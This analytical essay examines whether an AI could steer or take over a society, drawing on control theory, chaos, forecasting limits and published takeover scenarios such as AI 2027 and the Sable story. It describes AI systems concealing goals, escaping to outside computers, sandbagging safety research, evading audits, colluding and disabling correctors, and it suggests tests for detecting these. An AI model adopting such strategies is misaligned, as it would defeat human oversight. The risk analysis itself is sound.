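Even if every contractor, robot and copy did what it should, a storm, a rumour or a new mayor could still ruin the bridge AI's plan. The AI can try to foresee such events, or notice them early and correct course. Correcting course takes less foresight but has its own requirements, which some critics argue no AI could meet for a whole society.

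### What steering requires

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, a system is observable if measurements over some period are enough to work out its state. It is controllable if the available actions can take it from any state to any other in a limited time. Suppose two crews are painting the two ends of the bridge, and the AI sees only the total area painted. It can observe the total but not the gap between the crews, so it can't tell whether one is far behind and the other far ahead. If it can only offer both crews the same bonus, and they respond in the same way, it can control the total but not the gap, because the bonus speeds up both crews equally.

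A controller also needs enough different responses. Ross Ashby, one of the two men behind the good regulator theorem, stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose D different disturbances can occur and the controller has R responses. If no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, then

number of possible outcomes ≥ D / R

With 12 kinds of setback and 3 responses, the bridge project can end in at least 4 different ways, however well the AI matches responses to setbacks. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 12 responses. These figures assume that no response leads to the same outcome for two kinds of setback. The locked barrier is an exception because it deals with every kind of weather, and an AI that finds responses like this can manage with far fewer.

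Finally, the corrections have to be faster than the growth of the errors.

### A small error that doubles

Suppose 1% of the county's residents believe a false rumour that the repaired bridge is unsafe, and the AI hasn't noticed. If the number of believers doubles every month, the share after n months is

1% × 2ⁿ

or 64% after six months. (It can't double again, because the rumour runs out of people.)

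Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If the AI could detect a rumour a thousand times smaller, believed by one resident in 100,000, a rumour just too small to detect would take about ten months longer to reach 64%, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. In a county of 100,000 people, one resident in 100,000 is a single believer, so no survey could detect a smaller rumour.

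Regular correction works much better. Suppose the AI repeats the original survey of residents every month, and the county publicly answers any rumour the survey finds. The survey can miss a rumour that has reached only 1% of residents. Between surveys the rumour grows from 1% to 2%, and the county then brings it back to 1%. This can continue for years without the AI having to forecast more than a month ahead.

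The county's answers also have to be strong enough to keep up with the rumour. Suppose they can change the minds of at most 5% of residents a month. If the AI neglects its surveys for three months, the rumour reaches 8%. The county cuts it to 3%, it doubles to 6% over the next month, and the county cuts it to 1%. If the neglect lasts four months, the rumour reaches 16% and the county can no longer contain it. The county cuts it to 11%, but it doubles to 22%, falls to 17% and doubles again to 34%. Late reports also make the rumour harder to control. A 1% error in a two-month-old report has already grown to 4%, as if the survey were four times less accurate.

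### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to an AI with unlimited intelligence that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that uncertainty grows exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a tiny measurement error eventually makes a detailed forecast worthless. This is their answer to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined in 1814 that a mind that knew every force and position in nature could calculate the whole future. Weather forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but forecasts more than about 10 days ahead are worse than a guess based on the historical climate. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, and it can grow large enough to matter surprisingly quickly.

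Chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can forecast in January whether it will rain on the bridge on 14 July, but the AI can look up how often it rains in July. Heninger and Johnson point out that in harder cases the averages also change unpredictably. Human society may be one of these cases, but they don't prove it. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody has settled which description fits the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder.

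A LessWrong reader replies to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaotic systems can also be steered, because the effect of a tiny push grows too. In the county, a push that changes the rumour by 0.1 points today changes it by 6.4 points in six months. But if the AI knows today's figure only to within 1 point, its six-month forecast is uncertain by 64 points, ten times the effect of the push. So the AI has to keep measuring and pushing. Another reader concludes that if an AI's hold over somebody needs constant renewal, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break it.

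### Robot, puppet-master or psychohistorian

In 2024, supporters of a theory called substrate needs convergence contrasted three ways to picture a very capable AI. Someone who pictures a clever robot may expect it to cooperate with people or leave for space, because fighting isn't worth the trouble. Another picture is a puppet-master that controls factories and swarms of robots like pieces in a strategy game. It weighs what it would lose in a conflict against the resources it would gain, and it trusts its robots because it designed them.

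The third picture comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which Hari Seldon mathematically predicts the course of a galactic empire and redirects it with a few nudges. One unforeseen individual, the Mule, threatens the plan. Supporters of the theory say that an AI running a self-sufficient machine economy would have a task like Seldon's but not his luck. It would face unforeseen disruptions like the Mule at every scale, its models would keep going wrong in important ways, and pushing events harder would cause larger side effects.

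The puppet-master picture is the weakest of the three because it assumes the parts will be loyal. In Vaid's experiments, agents running on the same model learned to cheat from one another within a few rounds.

The theory goes much further than these pictures. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of it, claims that such a machine economy would evolve towards expanding until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life, and that nobody can build a safe one even in principle. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives the steps. An AI's control methods can't constrain most of the effects its parts have on their surroundings. Some of those effects help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply, so those parts become more common. Machines need different conditions from people, and the planet gradually changes to suit the machines.

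The first step is plausible but doesn't support the conclusion. A thermostat controls a room's temperature even though it doesn't control most other things about the room, such as dust and noise. Supporters of the theory have to show that an AI couldn't control the particular effects that would kill people. The second step depends on natural selection, which needs variation that gets copied, and designers can make copying errors very rare. If each stored copy of a design has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three copies gets that point wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Supporters answer that selection would also act on changes in hardware and surroundings that no program tracks. That may be true over long periods, but it doesn't prove impossibility.

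If the theory were right, it would also count against the account of a steering AI. The AI would lose control of its own factories and end up with a future it didn't choose, but this would not make people any safer.

### When people game the measurements

Feedback depends on honest measurements, and people often have reasons to falsify them. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) discusses this problem. Every controller works with a summary, such as a price, a census category or a language model's compressed version of its training text. The details a summary leaves out cause random noise at best and systematic errors at worst.

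One example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago, which sorted grain into a few broad grades. Suppose the top grade allowed 2% damaged grain. The owner of a grain store could buy two loads with 1% damage and a cheaper load with 4%, mix them, and sell all three at the top price. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how.

False measurements can also be deadly. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect this kind of contest between central and local officials to continue if language models write the reports, because local officials can shape the documents that the models read. A government that punishes dissent also suppresses the behaviour that would have shown it where unrest was coming from.

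An AI could compare harvest reports with satellite pictures, which are harder for local officials to fake. So measuring a society may still be possible, but these examples mean that an AI needs an independent check on any figure that people know it relies on. Farrell and Shalizi also grant that language models are unusually good at piecing together records scattered across a large organization, but they decline to predict whether central officials or their subordinates would gain more from this.

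### Limits to forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think unavoidable error in many fields is so large that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

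*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, prematurely counts these among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. By the summer of 2026, AI forecasters had roughly matched professionals but not meaningfully outperformed them. Some may be doing better, since Alexander believes forecasters who told him that their AI systems were beating prediction markets by a wide margin. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is still largely untested. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, but in experiments researchers have mostly asked people for signatures and small donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

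In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander estimates how much forecasting can still improve, and gives about 70% odds that AI forecasters will go well beyond the best people. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on box-office takings. Alexander objects that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. He makes three rough guesses at the limit by comparing the gains still available with past gains in forecasting and chess. By these guesses, if a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Over thousands of bets this advantage could earn a fortune, but the AI would still often be wrong about a single event, such as whether a particular minister will resign.

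Learning about a society is also slow. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes a related argument from Pinker, a psychologist, that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect this progress to stop at the human level. Both can be right, because a more intelligent AI would learn more from each observation but might still have to wait for results, such as whether a delivery of bearings fits.

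Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main position. In a 2025 restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by its capabilities.

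These limits apply most clearly to an AI that waits for people to adopt it. An AI acting without permission wouldn't have to wait for a county to rewrite its procedures, though it would still need money, access and someone to do the work. Limits outside the AI also protect people only while somebody maintains them, and a county that gives its AI every password removes many of them.

### The chess-engine argument

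Yudkowsky and Soares answer this line of criticism with a point Yudkowsky made about Deep Blue in 2008, that a chess engine's victory is easier to predict than its moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of their book's online companion, uses the engine Stockfish 17 to argue that a smarter AI's actions would be harder to predict but its success easier. A person can be sure the engine will win without foreseeing its moves, because it can work out where each move leads better than they can.

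This shows that we can say something about how a more capable system will behave. It is evidence that an AI would achieve its goals in the world only to the extent that the world resembles chess.

Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so Stockfish can compute exactly what position each move will produce. But the bridge AI can't observe what the inspector is thinking, and the county can change its rules halfway through. In games with luck or hidden information, a small advantage in skill shows reliably only over many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time, but has a 45% chance of losing the first. An AI that people would switch off after one failed attempt at taking control couldn't rely on a small advantage adding up over many attempts.

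Both sides in chess also start with equal pieces. According to Alexander, the best engines can now give top human players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, up from less than one in 1997. So greater skill can make up for a worse position, but only to some extent. An AI with no money, legal rights or machines of its own starts at a large disadvantage, and nobody knows how much of a disadvantage its skill could overcome.

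Lastly, a chess engine has only one opponent, who can't recruit allies or shut the engine down. When Stockfish plays another copy of itself, the game usually ends in a draw.

No AI has a record of steering societies comparable to Stockfish's record of winning chess games, either. The analogy therefore shows what would follow if an AI were far better than everyone else at steering the real world, but it is not evidence that any particular AI is that good.

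### Plans that need little prediction

Steering doesn't always require good forecasts. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that people cope with the weather mainly by being ready for whatever comes. Similarly, an expert pinball player can't calculate the ball's path far ahead but keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it.

Suppose the bridge AI needs one calm day for a crane lift, and 30% of days are calm. A permit for one day chosen months ahead gives it a 30% chance. If it gets a permit for any of ten days, and calm days are independent, its chance is

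1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

without any long-range forecast. The AI can also simplify its surroundings. A tent over the work site removes rain and dust from the list of disturbances, which in Ashby's terms reduces D. Or it can seek a position from which many paths lead to the goal, by keeping some money in reserve and finding a second supplier.

These methods greatly weaken the argument from chaos, but they cost money and often need somebody's consent. They also mean that unpredictability can harm people as well as help them, because an AI that depends on people it can't easily predict has more reason to want spare resources, to restrict what people can do or to replace them with machines. Farrell and Shalizi observe that when bureaucracies impose simple categories on a society, the society may come to resemble those categories or resist them. An AI that tried to make people predictable would also have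 to deal with such resistance.

### Rivals

Rivals, unlike storms, can change course in response to a forecast. Suppose AIs in ten counties all correctly forecast that crane firms would otherwise be quiet in June. If all ten book cranes for June, it becomes the busiest month of the year. Each AI would have to forecast the others' bookings, and better forecasting by all of them wouldn't necessarily help any of them.

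Opponents who know that an AI is predicting them can also act at random. Suppose an AI adds a false charge to one of ten invoices every month, and the county's auditor rolls a ten-sided die to choose which invoice to check. However well the AI understands the auditor, it can't predict the die, and the chance that the auditor catches it within a year is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Rivals don't need to be as intelligent as the AI if they can respond faster. A residents' group that answers every misleading leaflet the same afternoon may defeat an AI that plans brilliantly but acts only once a month. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay makes this point, but adds that the AI could still win by disabling the people who correct its pushes. That would usually be easier to notice than a nudge, and governments could respond with courts, police and control over electricity supplies.

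Another commenter objects that people often fail to get their way because others of similar ability stop them, and that an AI far more capable than everyone else wouldn't face that resistance. The objection is serious if only one such AI exists. If several companies have AIs of similar ability, people can use some of them to watch the others, as long as the AIs don't cooperate against people. The AI also faces the principal-agent problem with everyone it hires, so some of them may work against it.

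### Fine goals and coarse goals

How much all this limits an AI depends on what it wants.

| Goal | Outcomes that count as success | How long the AI must keep correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bridge shut this summer | Almost any serious failure | Perhaps not at all |
| Build up a reserve of money | Many amounts, from many sources | Months |
| Open the bridge on 1 July within budget | Very few | Until July |
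| Keep a country's laws as the AI prefers | Very few | Indefinitely |

The unchecked chain of ten workers reopened the bridge only about 35% of the time. An AI whose goal was to keep the bridge shut would succeed the other 65% of the time without doing anything. Destroying is generally easier than arranging, because complicated things have many more ways to fail than to work, and the destroyer doesn't need to know which failure will occur. Chaos therefore limits the outcomes people or an AI can aim for much more than it limits the damage an AI could do.

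Permanent control is at the other extreme. Even an AI with a 99% chance of keeping control each year would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, if the risk stayed the same. The early years matter most, because the AI could improve these odds by using them to weaken everyone who might oppose it. If an AI wanted to destroy human society and then build something in its place, the destruction would need only rough steering, but the building would need years of precise control.

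Coarse pushes can also fail because societies correct errors, as when hospitals treat the sick and engineers restore power. In the rumour example, the county recovered from 8% but not from 16%, so a destructive push has to be large or fast enough to overwhelm repair. Faster detection and stronger repair both raise that threshold. This is a good reason to take seriously the claim by Kapoor and colleagues that resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

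### Signs that control is failing

The clearest warning sign is that corrections keep getting larger. If the county has to change the minds of 1% of residents in March, 2% in April and 4% in May, and can't change more than 5% in a month, it is about to lose control even though the rumour is still small. An AI's operators can plot the size of each correction against the largest one the AI could make.

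A second pattern is a regular swing from too much to too little, which usually means that the reports are late or the corrections too strong. Suppose the AI is 10 tins of paint short and each month changes its stock by the previous month's shortage or surplus. Its monthly position will be

10 short, 10 short, level, 10 over, 10 over, level, 10 short

and so on forever. If it corrected only half of the previous month's figure, the swings would die away.

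Measurements can also disagree. If the contractor reports that the work is on schedule but photographs show bare steel, somebody is gaming the reports or the AI is measuring the wrong thing. A judge should especially check figures that affect somebody's pay or career. If forecasts were accurate until the AI began to act on them, that suggests people have started to respond to the AI.

The hardest failures to spot come from events for which the AI's model has no category. A judge can count how often the AI records something as unexpected, and check whether it then changes its model or only explains the event away. Claude Mythos 5, for example, explained away evidence that its targets were real. An AI that reports no surprises over a year of work in a real county is probably not looking closely enough.

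## Checking published scenarios against these requirements

Published accounts of AI taking over a society differ in the abilities they require. One describes a single AI far more intelligent than any person, while another describes hundreds of millions of AIs that are no more capable than skilled workers but all cooperate. The likelihood of each scenario depends on how many separate steps have to succeed and whether success at one step makes the others more likely.

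### Four scenarios

Bostrom's 2014 scenario has four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It soon does most of this work and becomes far more intelligent than people. It then makes a long-term plan in secret while behaving well, so that nobody shuts it down. Once it is strong enough to stop hiding, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about this part of the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined.

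Holden Karnofsky does without superpowers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposes that AIs about as capable as people cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could win. In his example, developers use 10³⁰ computing operations to train the first such AI, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could then run copies for a total of

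10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. They mostly behave well until they have property that people can't easily shut down, and then attack together.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it secretly holds back safety research that might expose it. Researchers find signs of this, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor,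 Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, directs the building of robot factories and makes a deal with the Chinese AI. The two AIs' joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030. In a second ending, the committee slows development and people keep control.

The Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book follows an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable develops strange preferences that nobody intended. Galvanic sees warning signs but carries on, and Sable escapes to computers outside the company's control. It gathers money and human helpers, and expands slowly because it still needs people. Eventually it becomes vastly more intelligent, and everyone dies.

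| | Bostrom's AI | Karnofsky's AIs | OpenBrain's AIs | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Makes a robust long-term plan | About human level, in huge numbers | Superhuman by the end of 2027 | Better than people's, but limited until late in the story |
| Preferences | Lasting goals that conflict with people's | A shared aim of overthrowing humanity | Drives from training, then one goal built into a successor | Strange and unintended |
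| Self-model | Good enough to redesign itself | Knows that people could shut it down | Comes to understand its own network in detail | Knows that its aims differ from Galvanic's |
| People | Deceives them until it no longer needs to | Recruits allies with promises, lies and threats | Advises officials and directs workers | Uses helpers who don't know its aims |
| Robots | Invents whatever it needs | Uses or builds robots and weapons | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | Needs them only when it replaces people |
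| Control | Stronger than the rest of civilization | Outnumbers people or has more resources | Waits until it is sure of winning | Nobody can contain it after it escapes |
| Assumption that carries the most weight | No other AI comes close to it | The AIs cooperate | AI research speeds up enormously | The first serious escape is final |

### Criticisms and replies

Bostrom limits his conclusion to a superintelligence that has no "intellectual peers" and faces no effective safety measures that people arranged in advance. So his scenario gives little information about a world in which several companies have AIs of similar ability.

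The computer scientist Ernest Davis also doubts that much more intelligence must bring much more power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his objection that the largest growth in our ancestors' brains came before they had any unusual power over nature. An AI might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over our fate. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided what happens to mice. He still thinks building agents much more intelligent than people is playing with fire, given how much human intelligence has changed the Earth.

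Readers in the group added that people 20,000 years ago had little of our power because they lacked the knowledge later generations built up. This objection applies less to modern AIs, which learn from what those generations wrote. But the AIs would still have to build or take over factories and power stations.

Karnofsky answers several common objections. He says people couldn't rely on unplugging the servers, because a large population of AIs would probably find a safe place to run, such as property owned by human allies. He argues that a balance of power between companies wouldn't help if the AIs on every side cooperated against people. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly once rebels see a chance of winning.

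These replies all rely on the AIs cooperating with one another. Karnofsky assumes they do so "for some weird reason" and leaves the justification for later posts. If half of the 300 million AIs sided with people, each side would have 150 million AIs, and people would also have their own armies and factories. His argument is a good reason to worry about united AIs, but it is not evidence that AIs would unite. Experiments have found that copies of a model pick up cheating from one another, but have not tested whether copies stay loyal to a secret plan.

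The best-known criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. The blogger titotal objected to the forecasting model behind them, especially to a curve on which the length of the tasks AIs can do becomes infinite by a finite date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whether the AIs start with one-minute tasks or one-day tasks. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model, but he rejected titotal's arguments against the value of such forecasts.

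In the same interview, host Daniel Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds in giving its successor the goal it wants when people had failed to do this with Agent-4. Lifland answered that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much effective research into the problem. He also suggested that an AI might only need to pass on goals it already has, but agreed that this doesn't fit the story, where Agent-5 gets a new one. His explanation therefore depends on Agent-4's superhuman ability, which no current experiment can test.

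Lifland also explained why Agent-4 doesn't escape. Leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the AIs still inside them, and people might notice it. If it stays, it can come to direct the company and then advise the government. This strategy works best if one company is far ahead, as OpenAI seemed to be when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland now expects a closer race. Filan pointed out that with three equal companies, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thinks the government might still pick a favourite, but adds that rival AIs could help catch one that went rogue.

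Speed matters even more to the story. OpenBrain goes from automating the work of the best programmers to superintelligence in nine months, and AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. At a fifth of the speed, the transition would take almost four years, and the committee could investigate for much longer before it had to vote. Lifland's more recent median estimate for roughly this transition is two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

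Critics of the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* object mainly to how much of the book's case depends on it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence, and that one of the book's three parts is fiction. The philosopher Will MacAskill objects in a short review that the book implicitly assumes a sudden jump in AI progress. On the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares call their setup plausible and easy to write. They say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible expansion from the plausible ones, and that the ending is their best guess about what is physically possible.

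A story can reveal which steps an argument depends on, though it can't show that events would go this way. The argument here depends on the escape being final. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Galvanic's decision to continue as the point of no return, because it is too late once a superhuman AI with alien preferences gets out. If weaker AIs escaped first and failed, people would get a warning and a chance to prepare.

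Sable has long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on, but AI in Context changed both features for simplicity in its video version. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for the scenario.

### Which steps have come closer

*AI 2027* gives dates, so its predictions can be checked against events. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that progress has run at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It judges the part about AI taking over coding in early 2026 to be very accurate. *AI 2027* was wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the update doubts that leading American companies are as secure as the scenario says.

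After publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, pushed back his median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work from 2028 to 2030. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

That date depends on how much AI already speeds up programmers. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated the speed-up at about four times. METR, an organization that tests AI, measured 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimates the speed-up at 2 and expects full automation when it reaches about 20. If the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, a speed-up of 2 reaches 20 in about 21 months, while a speed-up of 1.04 takes about 44.

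Several other steps have also become more feasible. AI forecasters roughly match professionals on questions about the next few months. AI can change opinions better than champion debaters, and Claude models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. The break-ins matter for Karnofsky's AIs and Sable, which both need computers their makers don't control. But Anthropic discovered the break-ins and found no hidden aims behind them, so they are not examples of the long concealment in these stories.

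There is less progress on getting particular officials to act against their interests. Sable and the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario might need this to win some of their allies. Agent-5 needs it less, because people already want its advice. *AI 2027* says its story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

Robots are furthest behind. By the end of 2028, the story has factories making a million new robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than even Denain and Rivière's ambitious estimate for humanoids two years later. The comparison is rough because the story includes other kinds of robot and has a superintelligence running the factories.

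### Combining the steps

Suppose a scenario has five requirements, and each has a 70% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

But if one underlying ability determines whether a system meets all five requirements, the chance of meeting them all is 70%. Giving these two possibilities equal weight puts the chance at about 43%. It can also be lower than 17% if meeting one requirement makes another harder. For example, an AI that recruits more helpers runs a greater risk that one will report it.

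Some of the requirements in the table probably do go together, since a better world model helps an AI to forecast, plan and argue. Preferences are different, because a brilliant planner may not want anything dangerous. A general rule covers all these cases:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Carlsmith uses this rule for his estimate. He gives each of his six premises a probability given that the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the premises are independent.

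| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
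| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Modest increases in the first five figures, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the result and reach his later estimate of more than 10%.

Long chains like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to avoid assigning high probabilities, and when they estimate a later step, they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90%, the total is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as an AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

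Chains can also produce estimates that are too high, because a vivid story makes each step feel natural and it is easy to overlook a condition the story leaves out. If a 5% estimate omits a necessary step with a 50% chance, the right answer is 2.5%. Carlsmith warns that his probabilities are subjective and his premises imprecise. Reviewers of his argument reached totals ranging from 0.00002% for the philosopher David Thorstad to more than 77% for Soares. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore most useful for showing where people disagree.

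Detailed stories need a different kind of care. Lifland recalls giving Agent-4's particular goal a chance of only 10 or 20%, but he told AXRP that any specific goal would be unlikely. Other goals could lead to the same outcome, and their probabilities add to the total. A story that includes only the most likely event each month would also be too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is

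1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

A judge can handle this by separating the steps an outcome depends on from the steps that could be replaced. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on the AI controlling the government, but people could lose control without being killed. Lifland gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources.

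### Danger without a single planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI will be a single agent. He describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a particular kind of task. One could translate documents, another could design bearings, and others could develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one of them pursuing a goal for the whole world. In the bridge example, separate services would check the calculations, compare the bids and book the crane, and the county engineer would choose the plan.

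Drexler expects little pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, and he thinks people can easily prevent secret cooperation between AI systems. The first claim conflicts with *AI 2027*, in which officials let Agent-5 make strategic decisions because rivals who did so would otherwise overtake them. Companies have since found many customers for agents, which counts against Drexler's view that general agents offer no compelling value. But he always treated agents as one kind of service, and an agent that fixes a program and then stops fits his picture. He doesn't claim that services are safe, since they could help malicious people, become addictive or make a dangerous agent easier to build.

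*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies the work and most of the tax revenue comes from data centres, a government has less reason to listen to its citizens. A county in this position might leave the bridge shut because no lorry driver or taxpayer it depends on uses the road. People who have lost economic influence would find it harder to defend their political influence. It would help if people used their own AIs to notice and resist this, but a country that slowed down to protect its citizens' role might still lose business to one that didn't.

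A third possibility is that people use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) point out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI that did their jobs could remove this obstacle. Davidson and his coauthors worry about AI that obeys a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and small groups that keep the best systems for themselves. In these cases the AI may do exactly what its user wants, so giving AI the intended goals wouldn't prevent a coup. Lifland said on AXRP that even the better ending of *AI 2027* might leave power highly concentrated, and that having several leading companies would make this less likely.

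### Telling these accounts apart

Many observable changes would fit every account. Officials might take more advice from AI, and AI might do more of the work, whether one AI was steering events, separate services were doing their tasks, or a future dictator was preparing a coup. In *AI 2027*, poverty has ended and most people believe the AI is safe, yet it kills them within months. Investigators couldn't tell from such trends which account was right, so they would have to intervene.

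A first test for a shared goal could be to block one route to it. If a county cancels a data centre and dozens of separate AI systems then start promoting another site unprompted, they are probably pursuing a shared goal. AI services of the kind Drexler describes would finish their tasks or report that they couldn't.

Another test is to replace the AI with one from a different company. If officials still ignore residents, the government's incentives are a more likely cause than one AI's plan. The test doesn't work if the new AI is cooperating with the old one, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the story.

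Investigators could test for a human plot by changing who gives the AI its orders. An AI with a secret loyalty might help one official to avoid an audit but refuse the same request from another. Training records could show who put the loyalty there. If the behaviour favours no person and nobody ordered it, it is more likely that the AI is following a plan of its own.

In the story, Agent-3, an older AI that tests Agent-4 for OpenBrain, also finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research. Noise should normally make performance worse, so the improvement suggests that it disrupted Agent-4's efforts to hold back. A real result like this would be strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but it wouldn't show what goal the AI was pursuing or whether other systems shared it.

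More than one account could be true. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work would be easier for a person or an AI to capture, so evidence of gradual disempowerment wouldn't rule out a later takeover.
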